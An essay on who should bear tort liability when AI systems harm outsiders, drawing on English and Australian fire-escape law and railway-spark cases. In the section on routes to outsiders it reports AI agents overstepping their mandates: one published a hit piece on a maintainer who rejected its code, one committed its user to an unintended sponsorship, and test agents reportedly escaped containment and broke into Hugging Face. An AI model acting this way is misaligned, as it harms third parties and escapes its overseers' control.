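# Who should bear liability when harm from an AI system spreads beyond its deployer

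## The chain from developer to outsider, and the legal terms

Tort law is the part of private law that lets an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury, even if the two never made a contract. It governs most of the harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does to people who never bought it, used it or agreed to its risks. Several firms usually stand between the system's maker and the person it hurts, and lawyers disagree about which of them should pay. Some would hold the firm that trained the underlying model liable whether or not it was careless. Others would hold that firm liable only for carelessness, and others would treat the model as a product and ask whether it was defective. Still others would look first to the businesses and individuals who used the model. English law has dealt with much the same question since 1401 in cases about fire escaping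 onto a neighbour's land.

### Who is in the chain

The *developer* is the firm that trains an AI model and controls or releases it. The *deployer* is the firm that uses an AI system in its own service or operations. One firm can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains models and runs ChatGPT on them. A *downstream user* is anyone who uses, adapts or builds on the system after the developer has supplied it, such as a teenager using a chatbot or a company selling software that runs on another firm's model. A deployer that gets its model from another firm is also a downstream user. An *outsider* is an injured person who has no contract with the developer, the deployer or the user.

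Other writers divide the chain differently, and the word "deployer" causes most of the confusion. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for firms that adapt a model to a particular job and pass it on. The paper's chain ends with a "recipient", who experiences what the system does but had no part in producing it. A recipient may have a contract with the user, as a bank's customer does with the bank, so the term is wider than "outsider".

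| Term used here | EU AI Act | Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider | Developer |
| Deployer | Deployer | User |
| Downstream user that builds on a model | Downstream provider | Deployer |
| Outsider | No defined term | Recipient |

How much control a developer keeps over a model depends on how it releases the model. In a closed release, customers send requests to a model that stays on computers under the developer's control, so the developer can watch for misuse, alter the model or cut a customer off. In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can download, copy and change them. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), stresses that a developer cannot take back an open release, and that a person with modest technical skill can remove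 the safeguards. A developer may also give one customer a copy of the weights, have a copy stolen, or keep the model in-house for its own research.

Knowledge, like control, is divided along the chain. Developers know their models' limits and known failures but not what customers will do with them, as Reed and colleagues describe. The firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically able, yet they tailor them to the settings where harm happens. The final user understands the job best but may never hear of a fault found further up the chain, partly because firms keep faults confidential. This mattered less with older, single-purpose systems. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), the developer and its customer often built such a system together and could both see what might go wrong, whereas later uses of a general-purpose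 model change the product itself. Suing is also difficult because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, especially since firms do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

It is difficult to measure how often AI harms outsiders. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) hand-coded 499 publicly reported incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the system, and most arose from the way somebody used it. An earlier study of 639 incidents, covering AI more broadly, found that the vast majority harmed the person directly using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI harming different people from older AI. That is plausible, but the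 difference may also reflect the earlier team's use of language models to classify incidents. Both studies depend on which incidents get reported, and Li's coders assumed the worst case when a record left the outcome unclear. Their study is good evidence that outsiders are commonly harmed, but poor evidence of the exact share.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents, from a collection of 9,001 dating from 2016 to September 2026, with what the companies involved had told American investors in their filings. Half of the 1,901 belonged to a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, compared with 2% of harms that fall on society at large, such as disinformation. American securities law requires companies to report what matters to investors, so an injury to somebody else tends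 to appear only once it threatens to cost the company money, and liability is one way that can happen. This explanation for the gap in disclosure fits the pattern but remains an inference, because the study observed disclosures and not costs.

### Three routes to an outsider

An AI system can harm outsiders when it acts beyond the place where somebody runs it. Many current systems work as agents, which means that a person sets a goal and the software chooses the steps, uses other programs and acts on outside systems by sending messages, placing orders or making payments. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a volunteer maintainer of shared software who rejected an agent's code contribution in February 2026. The agent then wrote and published a personal "hit piece" about him. Its operator had given it wide freedom to find bugs, respond to people and blog, and reportedly did not review the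 post before it was published. In another of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. The organisers threatened to bar him when he said he could not pay, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The Swiss businessman who had negotiated with the agent was left with a deal that its user had never meant to make. Harm can also come from an agent that its developer has neither sold nor released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped one of the company's own tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

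On the second route, the system works as its maker intended and a user turns it to harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. The wallet's owner is an outsider, and the thief is the obvious wrongdoer but may be penniless or impossible to find. Real cases include scam advertisements on Facebook that use faked video or images of real people. Malicious actors and misuse account for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, and for 1,706 of those the records list no firm that supplied or ran the system. A victim in such a case may not know whose model was involved. Some misuse is predictable, and the AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from human behaviour one could expect.

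The third route runs through firms that build on the model. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer gives a university a copy of its newest model, the university carelessly trains it further to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The patient may have some arrangement with the university but has none with the developer. The fault here arises in the middle of the chain. It can also arise at the start, in which case every product built on the model may inherit it, or from combining two components that each worked well enough alone. EU law deals with part of this problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the AI Act treats a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system as that system's provider.

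In all these routes, the firms in the chain can agree by contract in advance which of them will bear which loss. The outsider has no contract with them and can usually rely only on tort law.

### What the outsider has to prove

An AI system is not a legal person, so the outsider has to sue a firm or a human being instead. In an ordinary negligence claim, the outsider has to establish duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage.

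*Duty* means that the defendant owed people like the claimant an obligation to take care. It is usually easy to establish when the risk is bodily injury or property damage. It is much harder when the claimant has lost only money or suffered only distress, because American courts recognise a duty to guard against those losses only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan points out that if a developer's carelessness causes its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer has no claim under existing negligence doctrine.

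*Breach* means that the defendant fell short of reasonable care. The test is what a person did or failed to do, even when software made the decision. In English law there is generally no liability unless a human being ought to have spotted that something was wrong. Soyer and Tettenborn (2023) object in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability* that a mistake for which a human decision-maker would owe damages may therefore leave nobody liable when an algorithm makes it.

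*Factual cause* means that the harm would not have happened without the breach. It is often the most expensive of the five to prove when several firms are in the chain and nobody can read the model's inner workings.

*Proximate cause* limits a wrongdoer's liability for remote consequences, and courts commonly draw the line at what was foreseeable. Yao thinks agents make this test hard to apply, since the developer cannot predict which mistake a model will make and the user cannot predict which steps it will take. Some scholars reply that courts should ask about the general kind of harm, because everyone can foresee that agents will sometimes go wrong. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty, but thinks it does not help divide the blame among several parties. In California, AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence in itself, that the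 system acted autonomously.

*Damage* means a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Courts distinguish bodily injury, property damage, injury to dignity or reputation, and *pure economic loss*, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. Pure economic loss gets the least protection. Harm spread thinly across a whole society, such as the harm from disinformation, may leave no individual with a claim.

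Those five elements describe *negligence*, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Strict liability* is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care, so the claimant doesn't have to prove breach but must still prove causation and damage. *Product liability* is the liability of a product's makers and sellers for harm caused by a defect in it. Whether the claimant must prove fault depends on the type of defect and the place.

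Of the three, only negligence clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, according to Ramakrishnan. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce addressed harm that nobody caused deliberately in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, published in July 2026. The Taskforce proposes to apply existing principles to the new cases, relying on a "well-developed flexible common law system", as quoted in Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026).

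### Why compare it with fire

Fire and AI pose a similar liability problem because both are useful and the harm they cause varies widely. A spark may do no damage or destroy a whole street, depending on the wind, the season and what stands nearby. People usually light fires for good reasons, such as warmth, clearing land or driving an engine, so a rule that is too harsh discourages useful fires, while one that is too lenient leaves neighbours to bear the losses. Similarly, one wrong instruction from an AI agent may pass unnoticed or shut down a business, and the programming tutor that helped the thief has also taught many honest students.

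The comparison with fire fails in some respects. Unlike fire, software can be copied, so one flaw may exist in thousands of businesses at once, and a stolen or published model may turn up anywhere. Fire spreads by physical contact, but an agent does its damage through computers owned by other people, who decided what to connect and what to secure, and a court may ask why they left those computers open to it. Fire also destroys buildings, crops and goods, which negligence law readily protects, whereas much of the harm from AI is money lost from an account or an unwanted transaction, where the duty of care is narrowest.

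### The cold stores

A hypothetical example helps in comparing the rules. A logistics company, the deployer, runs a developer's model as an agent that sends temperature settings to cold stores owned by other companies. The stores hold $12 million of stock belonging to 40 outside firms, the outsiders, none of which has a contract with the logistics company or the developer. If the stock spoiled, these firms would lose property, so the rule limiting claims for pure economic loss would not apply to them. It would apply to a shop that lost sales because its supplier's stock had spoiled.

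Each year there is a 4% chance that a wrong setting spoils the stock. The developer could run a $300,000 test that would cut this chance to a quarter of its present level. The logistics company could halve the chance by spending $50,000 to limit the agent's permissions, meaning the settings it can change without a person's approval.

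## Liability for spreading fire in England and Australia, 1401 to 2012

### The householder and his fire

In 1401, English towns were built largely of wood and people lit fires every day. That year, in *Beaulieu v Finglam*, Justice Markham stated that a householder had to keep his fire from spreading and had to pay if it burned his neighbour's house. Lawyers called this rule the custom of the realm because it bound everyone without a statute. It later became known as *ignis suus*, Latin for "his fire".

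"His" fire included fires that other people had started. Markham wrote that a householder was liable to his neighbour if a servant or guest left a candle where it could set the house alight, but not if a stranger set the fire against his will. In *Crogate v Morris* (1675) the court said he was also liable for a friend who came to stay. Some modern judges have thought that the householder was liable simply because he occupied the house. Ogus (1969) replies in *Vagaries in Liability for the Escape of Fire* that occupation alone would have made him liable for strangers too, so liability must also have depended on control. The loss therefore fell on the person who could decide who came into the house, even if someone else had been careless there.

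In *Turberville v Stamp* (1697), a man burning stubble let the fire cross into the next field, where it burned his neighbour's clothes. After a jury found for the neighbour, the defendant's lawyer argued that the custom covered only fires in houses, since a fire out of doors could not be called the householder's own. The judges held that the fire was his because he had kindled it on his own ground, and that he owed the same care in a field as at home. They based both duties on an old maxim that people must use their own property so as not to injure anyone else's. They added that he would have had a good defence if a sudden wind had carried the fire across without any negligence by him or his servants, but the jury had found negligence, so he had to pay.

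Lawyers still disagree about whether this was strict liability. A short history in Estates Gazette treats it as strict, because the neighbour didn't have to prove negligence and only an act of God or of a stranger excused the landowner. Justice McKenna took a similar view in *Mason v Levy Autoparts of England Ltd* (1967). The Latin pleadings in the old cases accuse the defendant of keeping his fire *negligenter*, which suggests a fault rule, but the tort scholar Percy Winfield argued that the word did not yet have its modern meaning. Steele and Merkin's *Insurance between neighbours* describes how Lord Justice Ward followed Winfield in *Stannard v Gore* (2012). On that reading, a man kept his fire *negligenter* whenever it got out, unless a stranger or misadventure caused the escape.

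Lord Justice Lewison, who sat with Ward, took the narrower view that the custom concerned fires lit on purpose, which would exclude a haystack that caught fire by itself. The remark about the wind in *Turberville v Stamp* also counts against a fully strict rule, since the judges would have excused a man who had not been careless. The old reports fit best with a rule in which the neighbour had only to show where the fire came from, and the defendant then had to prove that it was beyond his control.

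### Fires that "accidentally begin"

Parliament changed the rule in 1707, four decades after the Great Fire of London, in an Act that was mainly about preventing fires. In *Filliter v Phippard* (1847), Lord Denman, the Chief Justice, listed the three causes Parliament had in mind: too little water, defective walls between houses, and careless servants. A servant whose negligence started a fire had to pay £100, which the churchwardens shared out among the victims, or go to prison for eighteen months. Section 6 protected the servant's master by barring suits against anyone in whose house or chamber a fire should "accidentally begin". Parliament re-enacted the clause as section 86 of the Fires Prevention (Metropolis) Act 1774 and extended it to barns, other buildings and land. Section 86 is still in force and, despite the Act's title, applies outside London.

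Parliament did not say whether a fire that began through carelessness was an accident. The legal writers Blackstone and Bacon, closer in time to the Act, thought that it was, which would protect even a careless householder from his neighbours' claims. Before a court settled the point, another fire case, *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), established what carelessness meant. A farmer stacked damp hay without proper ventilation near his neighbour's property and, despite warnings that it might catch fire, left it there until it did. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly on his own best judgment, and that the law should not punish him for lacking the highest intelligence. The court asked instead what a person of ordinary prudence would have done, because a standard based on each defendant's abilities would vary from person to person. Ordinary prudence is still the basic test of breach in negligence.

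Ten years later, in *Filliter v Phippard*, Lord Denman held that the Act did not cover negligent fires. He accepted that "accidental" sometimes means only "not deliberate", but thought it more reasonable to read it here as "not negligent", since the other reading would encourage carelessness. The Act therefore covered only fires that started by pure chance or that nobody could trace to a cause. Steele and Merkin describe him as attributing a sensible purpose to Parliament long after the event. His reading has been accepted ever since, and a neighbour now has to show that somebody started the fire deliberately or negligently, or negligently let it spread.

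It remains unclear why Parliament passed the clause. Ogus argues that it only settled doubts about which fires came within the old custom. Lord Justice Ward surmised that it removed a presumption of negligence, so that the neighbour had to prove the householder's fault. Lewison thought that Parliament had abolished liability without negligence altogether, and the wording supports this view, because the clause applies notwithstanding "any law, usage or custom to the contrary". There is little evidence from the time. The City of London's aldermen repeatedly ordered reprints of the clause punishing servants, but not of this one. Ogus found a Scottish borough law of about 1270 that spared the owner of the house where a fire began because he was "burdened with sorrow and heaviness enough", but he found no similar English custom.

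The dispute matters in practice because, if Parliament abolished all liability for blameless fires in the eighteenth century, judges could not properly restore it in the nineteenth under another name.

### Rylands v Fletcher

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks owned a mill in Lancashire and wanted a reservoir to supply it. They hired an engineer and a contractor and took no part in the work. Five old mine shafts filled with soil and rubbish lay under the site. The engineer and contractor noticed the shafts but did not take reasonable care over them. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine nearby.

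Fletcher first sued in negligence and lost in the Court of Exchequer, where a majority held that he had no claim without negligence. He then argued that the mill owners were liable even if they had not been negligent. He won in the Court of Exchequer Chamber in 1866, and the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the decision in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). The following rule comes from Justice Blackburn's 1866 judgment, with an addition by Lord Cairns in 1868.

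1. The defendant brings something onto his land for his own purposes, and collects and keeps it there. Lord Cairns contrasted two earlier mining cases. In one, water ran down into a neighbour's mine by gravity and the owner of the higher mine was not liable. In the other, the owner had pumped the water up first, and he was.
2. The thing is likely to do mischief if it escapes. It may be harmless where it is, as water is in a sound reservoir.
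3. The use of the land is "non-natural". Blackburn had spoken only of things "not naturally there", and Lord Cairns turned this into a test of how the defendant was using his land.
4. The thing escapes from the defendant's land.
5. The damage is the natural consequence of the escape.

A defendant who met this description had to keep the thing in "at his peril". Lord Cranworth, the other judge who gave reasons in 1868, said that such a defendant was liable however careful he had been. The defendant could avoid liability by showing that the claimant was at fault, or perhaps that an act of God had caused the escape. Later judges also accepted the defence that a stranger had caused it.

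Blackburn reasoned that the harm could not have happened if the defendant had not brought the thing there, and that the neighbour had done nothing to cause it. The rule also made the mill owners pay for the carelessness of the people they had hired. The case was decided amid public fear of reservoirs, after one near Sheffield burst in March 1864 and killed about 250 people. Blackburn insisted that he had invented nothing, but in 2003 Lord Hoffmann thought the case was the first in which an English court had clearly imposed liability for an escape that nobody had intended or could reasonably have foreseen.

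Blackburn gave cattle, water, filth and stenches as examples of things that escape, but not fire. He soon applied the rule to sparks from a railway engine. Its use for other fires began with *Musgrove v Pandelis* (1919). Musgrove rented rooms above a garage where Pandelis kept a car. When Pandelis's inexperienced chauffeur tried to start the engine, the petrol in the carburettor caught fire. The fire would have burned itself out if he had turned off the petrol tap at once, but he delayed, and it destroyed Musgrove's rooms.

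Pandelis relied on the 1774 Act and lost. Lord Justice Bankes said that the old common law had made a man liable for fire on three separate grounds: its mere escape, negligence or deliberate action, and the *Rylands* principle, which existed before anyone gave it that name. He asked why the Act should cover fires caused by dangerous things if it did not cover negligent fires. The chauffeur's delay was also negligent, and an employer is liable for his employee's negligence at work, so the court could have reached the same result without *Rylands*. Lord Justice Duke gave this negligence as a further reason for the decision.

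Almost fifty years later, in *Mason v Levy Autoparts of England Ltd*, McKenna followed *Musgrove* with some reluctance. He rejected Bankes's history because he thought the old law had only one ground of liability for fire, but he felt bound by the result and restated the test to fit it. A defendant would be liable if he brought onto his land things likely to catch fire, kept them in conditions where a fire would probably spread to his neighbour, and did so in a non-natural use of the land. Under that test, he could be liable even if the dangerous things never left his land, as long as the fire spread beyond it.

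### The House of Lords narrows the rule

While lower courts were extending the rule to fires, the House of Lords was narrowing it. Mrs Read, an inspector at a munitions factory, was injured by an exploding shell during the Second World War. In *Read v J Lyons & Co* (1947), she did not allege negligence. Her lawyers asked the House to turn *Rylands* into a general principle that an enterprise is liable for harm from the unusual risks it creates. The House refused because the rule concerned the rights of neighbouring occupiers and nothing had escaped from the factory.

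In *Cambridge Water Company v Eastern Counties Leather Plc* (1993), a tannery had spilled a cleaning solvent on its floor for years. The solvent seeped into the ground and reached the water company's drinking-water borehole 1.3 miles away. Lord Goff called the storage of such chemicals "an almost classic case of non-natural use". The tannery still won, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen that spills of this kind would spoil the water. A defendant can therefore be liable for an escape he could not have foreseen, but only if the kind of damage was foreseeable. Lord Goff also thought that strict liability for high-risk operations should generally come from Parliament, which could name the activities and set precise limits.

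The House of Lords restated the rule in *Transco plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003). A council's water pipe had failed, without negligence, in a tower block of 66 flats. The water soaked an old railway embankment until it collapsed and left a gas main unsupported, and the gas company spent £93,681 making it safe. Lord Bingham held that the defendant must have done something that he recognised, or ought to have recognised, as creating "an exceptionally high risk" if there were an escape. The use of the land must also be "extraordinary and unusual". Piping water to flats met neither condition. Because the rule protects interests in land, people injured by an escape cannot use it to recover damages for their injuries.

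Lord Hoffmann said that all the effort judges and writers had spent on the rule had "brought forth a mouse", because so little of it was left. It did not cover works authorised by statute, which included most of the really dangerous ones, such as the reservoir that burst in 1864. Vandalism and freak weather, both common causes of escapes, excused the defendant. If neither was present, the escape usually suggested negligence anyway. Counsel could not find a reported case since the Second World War in which a claimant had won under the rule.

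The council invited the House to abolish the rule, as the High Court of Australia had done in 1994, and the House refused. Lord Bingham thought it was still just to make somebody pay without fault for a small class of disasters. He also pointed out that Parliament had passed laws on water and reservoirs apparently believing that the rule existed, that the House had declined to drop it only ten years earlier, and that French and German law protected neighbouring landowners in a similar way.

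### Three thousand tyres

Mark Stannard fitted tyres on a trading estate in Hereford. He kept about 3,000 tyres there, some on racks and others in tall piles, with a few piles against the wall he shared with Robert Gore's business. On the evening of 4 February 2008, after he had locked up, an electrical fault started a fire in his workshop. Tyres do not catch fire easily, but once alight they burn fiercely and are hard to put out. Ten fire engines came but could not save Gore's building.

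The trial judge found no negligence in the wiring or appliances, but still held Stannard liable under *Rylands* because the fire had escaped, the tyres made any fire much worse, and their haphazard storage was out of the ordinary. In *Gore v Stannard (trading as Wyvern Tyres)* (2012), which most lawyers call *Stannard v Gore*, all three Court of Appeal judges disagreed that he was liable.

The judges' main ground was that the thing that escapes must be the thing the defendant brought onto his land. Stannard had brought tyres, which stayed on his premises and burned there. The fire escaped, but he had not brought it onto the land. The judges also held that tyres were not exceptionally dangerous, and that keeping a large stock of them was ordinary for a tyre business on an industrial estate. Ward accepted that fire itself could be the dangerous thing if the occupier had started it deliberately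 or negligently, but said that even then, lighting a fire on one's own land may well be an ordinary use of it.

*Why is the Law of Fire like a student fridge?* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2012) notes that Lewison's version limits *Rylands* to fires lit on purpose, which makes it no wider than *ignis suus* as he understood it. Ward's version also covers negligent fires, but this adds little in practice because the neighbour could sue in negligence for those. Steele and Merkin also find it hard to see how someone who carelessly starts a fire has "accumulated" it for their own purposes.

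The judges disagreed about the 1774 Act. Etherton held that it was no defence to a *Rylands* claim, because *Musgrove* had decided the point and bound the court. Ward also seems to have thought the question settled, though he thought the case would be decided differently today. Lewison would have rejected both *Musgrove* and *Mason*. He relied on a dilemma that the Law Commission, which reviews English law, had posed in 1970. If *Rylands* grew out of older liabilities, including liability for fire, the Act's protection should carry over to it, but if it was new, judges should not have used it to get round a rule that Parliament had already made.

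Steele and Merkin would prefer Lewison's approach if historians could establish what the Act was for, because the majority's reasoning depends on the technical meaning of "escape". Their criticism is fair, since the neighbour's building burns just as badly whether a tyre or the fire from a tyre crosses the boundary. The trial judge had also found that the tyres made this fire so severe. The same technicality would be a problem for a claimant using *Rylands* against the developer of an AI model, because the model may never leave the developer's computers, while the instruction it sends does damage somewhere else.

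Elleray (2016), in *Fire Damage to Property and the Non-negligent Defendant*, concludes that a blameless occupier might still be strictly liable for a spreading fire in an extreme case, though he knows of no modern reported example. Ward advised property owners to insure against fire.

### A fire that somebody else started

Without *Rylands*, a neighbour has to prove negligence, which may seem hard when the occupier did not start the fire. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), lightning set fire to a tall red gum tree on Goldman's land in Western Australia. He sensibly had the tree cut down, but then left the fire to burn out when he could have put it out with water. It spread and damaged his neighbours' land.

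The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held Goldman liable. An occupier who knows of a hazard on his land must take reasonable steps to remove or reduce it, whether people or nature created it. The 1774 Act would not have helped Goldman, because he had negligently let the fire spread, even though it had begun by chance.

In *Goldman*, the Privy Council softened the standard for occupiers facing a hazard they did not create. They need do only what is reasonable in their own circumstances, so the law expects less of a poor or frail occupier than of a rich one with men and equipment. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, the farmer's limited judgment was no excuse because he had built the haystack himself. Lewison adopted *Goldman* in 2012 as the law for fires that nobody lit deliberately, adding that reasonable care might call for special precautions where a business stores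 things that burn easily.

Similar reasoning would apply in the cold-store example if the logistics company noticed that its agent had sent a wrong temperature setting and did nothing. The mistake might be entirely the developer's, but the company would know of the danger and could quickly correct the setting.

### Burnie and the duty that cannot be handed over

The Burnie Port Authority, in Tasmania, owned a building where General Jones Pty Ltd stored a large quantity of frozen vegetables in cold rooms. The Authority hired a contractor to extend the building. With the Authority's knowledge, the contractor stacked cartons of Isolite close to where its workers would be welding. Isolite is an expanded polystyrene insulation that burns fiercely after sustained contact with a flame. The welders were careless, sparks or molten metal landed on the cartons, and the fire destroyed the building and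 the vegetables.

Three courts held the Authority liable, each for a different reason. The trial judge relied on *ignis suus*. He rejected negligence, and he rejected *Rylands* because welding was an ordinary use of the premises. The Full Court of Tasmania applied *Rylands*, which it thought had absorbed *ignis suus*, because it considered the welding a non-natural use. In 1994 the High Court of Australia held, by five judges to two, that negligence governed the whole matter.

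Paterson's *Rylands v Fletcher into Negligence* sets out the majority's reasoning. Judges had qualified the *Rylands* rule so often that nobody could predict what counted as "dangerous" or "non-natural". Courts had applied the rule to trees, water, gas, electricity and fire in some cases but not in others. Negligence had meanwhile expanded to cover the same situations, and foreseeability had become part of both. The majority thought it unlikely that a claimant who could win under *Rylands* would now lose in negligence.

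A person who hires a competent contractor has normally done all that reasonable care requires, so General Jones would ordinarily have recovered only from the welders' firm. The majority avoided this result by imposing a *non-delegable duty*, which is a duty to ensure that care is taken. If the contractor is careless, the person who hired it has broken the duty, even if he chose it carefully. Australian courts already imposed such duties on employers towards their workers, on hospitals towards patients and on schools towards pupils. In each of those relationships one side has control and the other is specially dependent on it. The majority found the same features in the relationship between an occupier who allows dangerous work and the people outside, who have no right to control what happens on the premises and may not know about it.

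The duty applies only to dangerous activities. The court looks at how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, and asks whether a reasonable person would think special precautions necessary. Welding and storing Isolite can each be safe, but combining them was dangerous. The majority said that for a very dangerous activity, reasonable care might amount "practically to a guarantee of safety".

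Paterson supports the decision overall but finds weak points in the reasoning. The majority said the duty was fair partly because the occupier can choose a good contractor and insist on care. But an ordinary duty already requires a careful choice, and the contractor is usually better placed to supervise the work. In practice, the claimant needs to sue the occupier only when the contractor cannot pay. The test for danger is also somewhat circular, since it requires special care wherever a reasonable person would think special care necessary. *Strict Liability Restricted*, a 1994 commentary in the *University of Tasmania Law Review*, objects that the majority brought strict liability back under the name of negligence. The decision also left a small gap, because a neighbour can recover nothing if a dangerous thing escapes and nobody was careless.

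The two dissenting judges, Brennan and McHugh, wanted to keep *Rylands* as a separate rule. McHugh thought it unwise to give up strict liability when businesses used so much oil, gas, chemicals and radioactive material. But both agreed with the trial judge that welding was not a non-natural use, and they would have held the Authority not liable at all. General Jones won because the majority, who abolished strict liability, still held the Authority liable.

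If a court extended the majority's reasoning from land to software, the logistics company could owe a non-delegable duty to the 40 firms with stock in the cold stores. It would then have to pay if the developer's carelessness spoiled their stock, even if it had chosen the most reputable developer on the market. This could matter a great deal to the firms because, unlike the logistics company, they cannot inspect the agent, limit its permissions or choose whose model it runs on. They would still have to prove that somebody had been careless.

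An English court would probably decide a case like *Burnie* the same way, but under an older rule. In *H & N Emanuel Ltd v Greater London Council* (1971), a council's contractor lit a fire to burn rubbish on a site, although the contract forbade it, and the fire damaged neighbouring property. The council had to pay. Lord Denning said that an occupier is liable for fires caused by the negligence of his employees, his contractors, his guests and anyone else on the land with his permission, and that only a stranger's negligence excuses him. Markham gave the same list in 1401, except that he did not include contractors or require negligence. If nobody has been careless, an Australian neighbour normally bears his own loss, while an English one may still try to claim under the rule in *Rylands*, as narrowed by *Transco*.

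## Railway sparks and who paid for them

A steam locomotive draws air through its fire so hard that red-hot cinders fly out of the chimney and land on other people's fields. Blackburn's reasoning in *Rylands v Fletcher* implied that a railway company should pay for whatever the cinders burned, since it had brought the fire there for its own purposes. British companies mostly avoided paying because Parliament had authorised their engines and they persuaded the courts that they had taken enough care. Several American states made railways pay even when they were not at fault.

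### The demand for spark arrestors

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel told a House of Lords committee in 1836 that locomotives often set fire to hay and corn stacks, and that the companies found it worthwhile to pay the owners and keep it quiet. *Railway Sparks* (Wilde, 2019) describes the remedy that engineers discussed with the committee, a *spark arrestor*, which was usually a wire mesh over or inside the chimney that caught cinders. The mesh also obstructed the draught, which weakened the engine. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway had fitted some, mainly because its engines had set fire to the cotton they were pulling.

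The committee thought that no arrestor yet worked well enough for Parliament to require one. It recommended instead that railways pay for all fire damage through a quick and cheap procedure, to give them a reason to find a better device. Parliament did not act on the recommendation. In 1842 Lord Howick asked William Gladstone, the minister responsible for railways, to add a clause on liability for fires to a safety Bill, and Gladstone refused.

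The courts therefore had to settle the matter, and in 1841 they held that the owner of a burned stack of beans had to prove negligence. They soon made this easy. In *Piggot v Eastern Counties Railway* (1846), which concerned burned farm buildings, the judges treated the fire itself as evidence of negligence that the company had to rebut. Expert witnesses said that only arrestors would stop the sparks, and the court compared arrestors to muzzles on dangerous animals. In 1858 the owner of a plantation of young firs won by showing only that the sparks had come from a passing train. The law still required negligence, but a company without arrestors had little chance of disproving it.

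### Statutory authority

The companies' best defence came from *R v Pease* (1832), in which prosecutors charged the directors of the Stockton and Darlington Railway with public nuisance because its engines had made horses bolt on a nearby road. The company's solicitor had put a clause into its Act of Parliament expressly allowing steam locomotives. Justice Parke reasoned that nobody could run a railway without doing some harm, and that Parliament must have thought the public benefit worth it. This became the defence of *statutory authority*, under which a body that does what an Act allows is not liable for harm it could not have avoided with proper care.

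In *Vaughan v Taff Vale Railway*, sparks from an engine burned eight acres of woodland, although everyone accepted that the company had done everything practicable to make the engine safe. Baron Bramwell, the trial judge, still thought the company liable because, if fires kept happening despite every precaution, running the engine was itself blameworthy. The Court of Exchequer Chamber reversed the decision in 1860. Chief Justice Cockburn accepted that someone who keeps a dangerous instrument may be liable without negligence, but not when Parliament has authorised its use and the user has taken every precaution.

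A strict rule for sparks appeared briefly after *Rylands*. The Festiniog Railway's Act of 1832 did not mention locomotives, so in *Jones v Festiniog Railway* (1868) Blackburn held the company liable for a burned haystack even though it had not been negligent. Most other companies' Acts did authorise locomotives, and in *Hammersmith and City Railway v Brand* (1869), a case about vibration from trains, the House of Lords endorsed the defence of statutory authority. Engines on public roads remained under the strict rule, so a farmer's rights depended on whether the engine that burned his crop had been running on rails. In a road case of 1880, Bramwell said that the owner of a profitable machine could pay for the damage it did, and that a machine whose earnings could not cover its damage did the public more harm than good.

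Parke's assumption that Parliament had weighed the harm is weak for fires. *The Field*, a magazine for landowners, doubted in 1899 that Parliament would have granted such an immunity if it had considered these fires. The defence left the loss with the neighbours, as some proposed legal shields for AI developers would leave losses with outsiders.

### How the companies lowered the standard of care

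Statutory authority never excused negligence, so the railways would have had to pay for many fires if the courts had kept to *Piggot*. Wilde shows how the companies weakened that standard over the next forty years. In *Fremantle v London and North Western Railway* (1861), the judge told the jury to weigh the danger of fire against the cost and trouble of a remedy and its effect on the engine. The landowner won that case, but the test let the companies argue about engineering, which they understood far better than their opponents.

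*Groom v Great Western Railway* (1892) shows how unevenly matched the two sides could be in these cases. The company admitted that its engine had burned stacks of crops worth £1,164. Its chief locomotive engineer said that arrestors would add only £300 to a yearly budget of £1.3 million, but argued that they spoiled the draught and could even produce more sparks. Several of the country's leading engineers supported him, while the claimant's experts had worked mostly on ships and Indian railways. The judge made clear which side he believed, and the jury found for the company in ten minutes.

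The following year, the House of Lords held in *Port-Glasgow and Newark Sailcloth v Caledonian Railway* that a company had to use the "best practicable means" of preventing sparks. The engine had no arrestor, but its new type of exhaust pipe, designed to save fuel, also reduced sparks. The company admitted that it had never tested the pipe together with an arrestor, but it won. In a similar case in 1895, a jury found that adding an arrestor would have minimised the danger and awarded Lord Shaftesbury £400. The judges overturned the award because reasonable care did not mean doing the best thing possible.

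Claimants had to prove that the two devices would work together, but only the railways could run the trials, and the law did not require them to. The 40 firms in the cold-store example could face the same difficulty if the developer never ran its $300,000 test, because they would have to prove what the test would have found.

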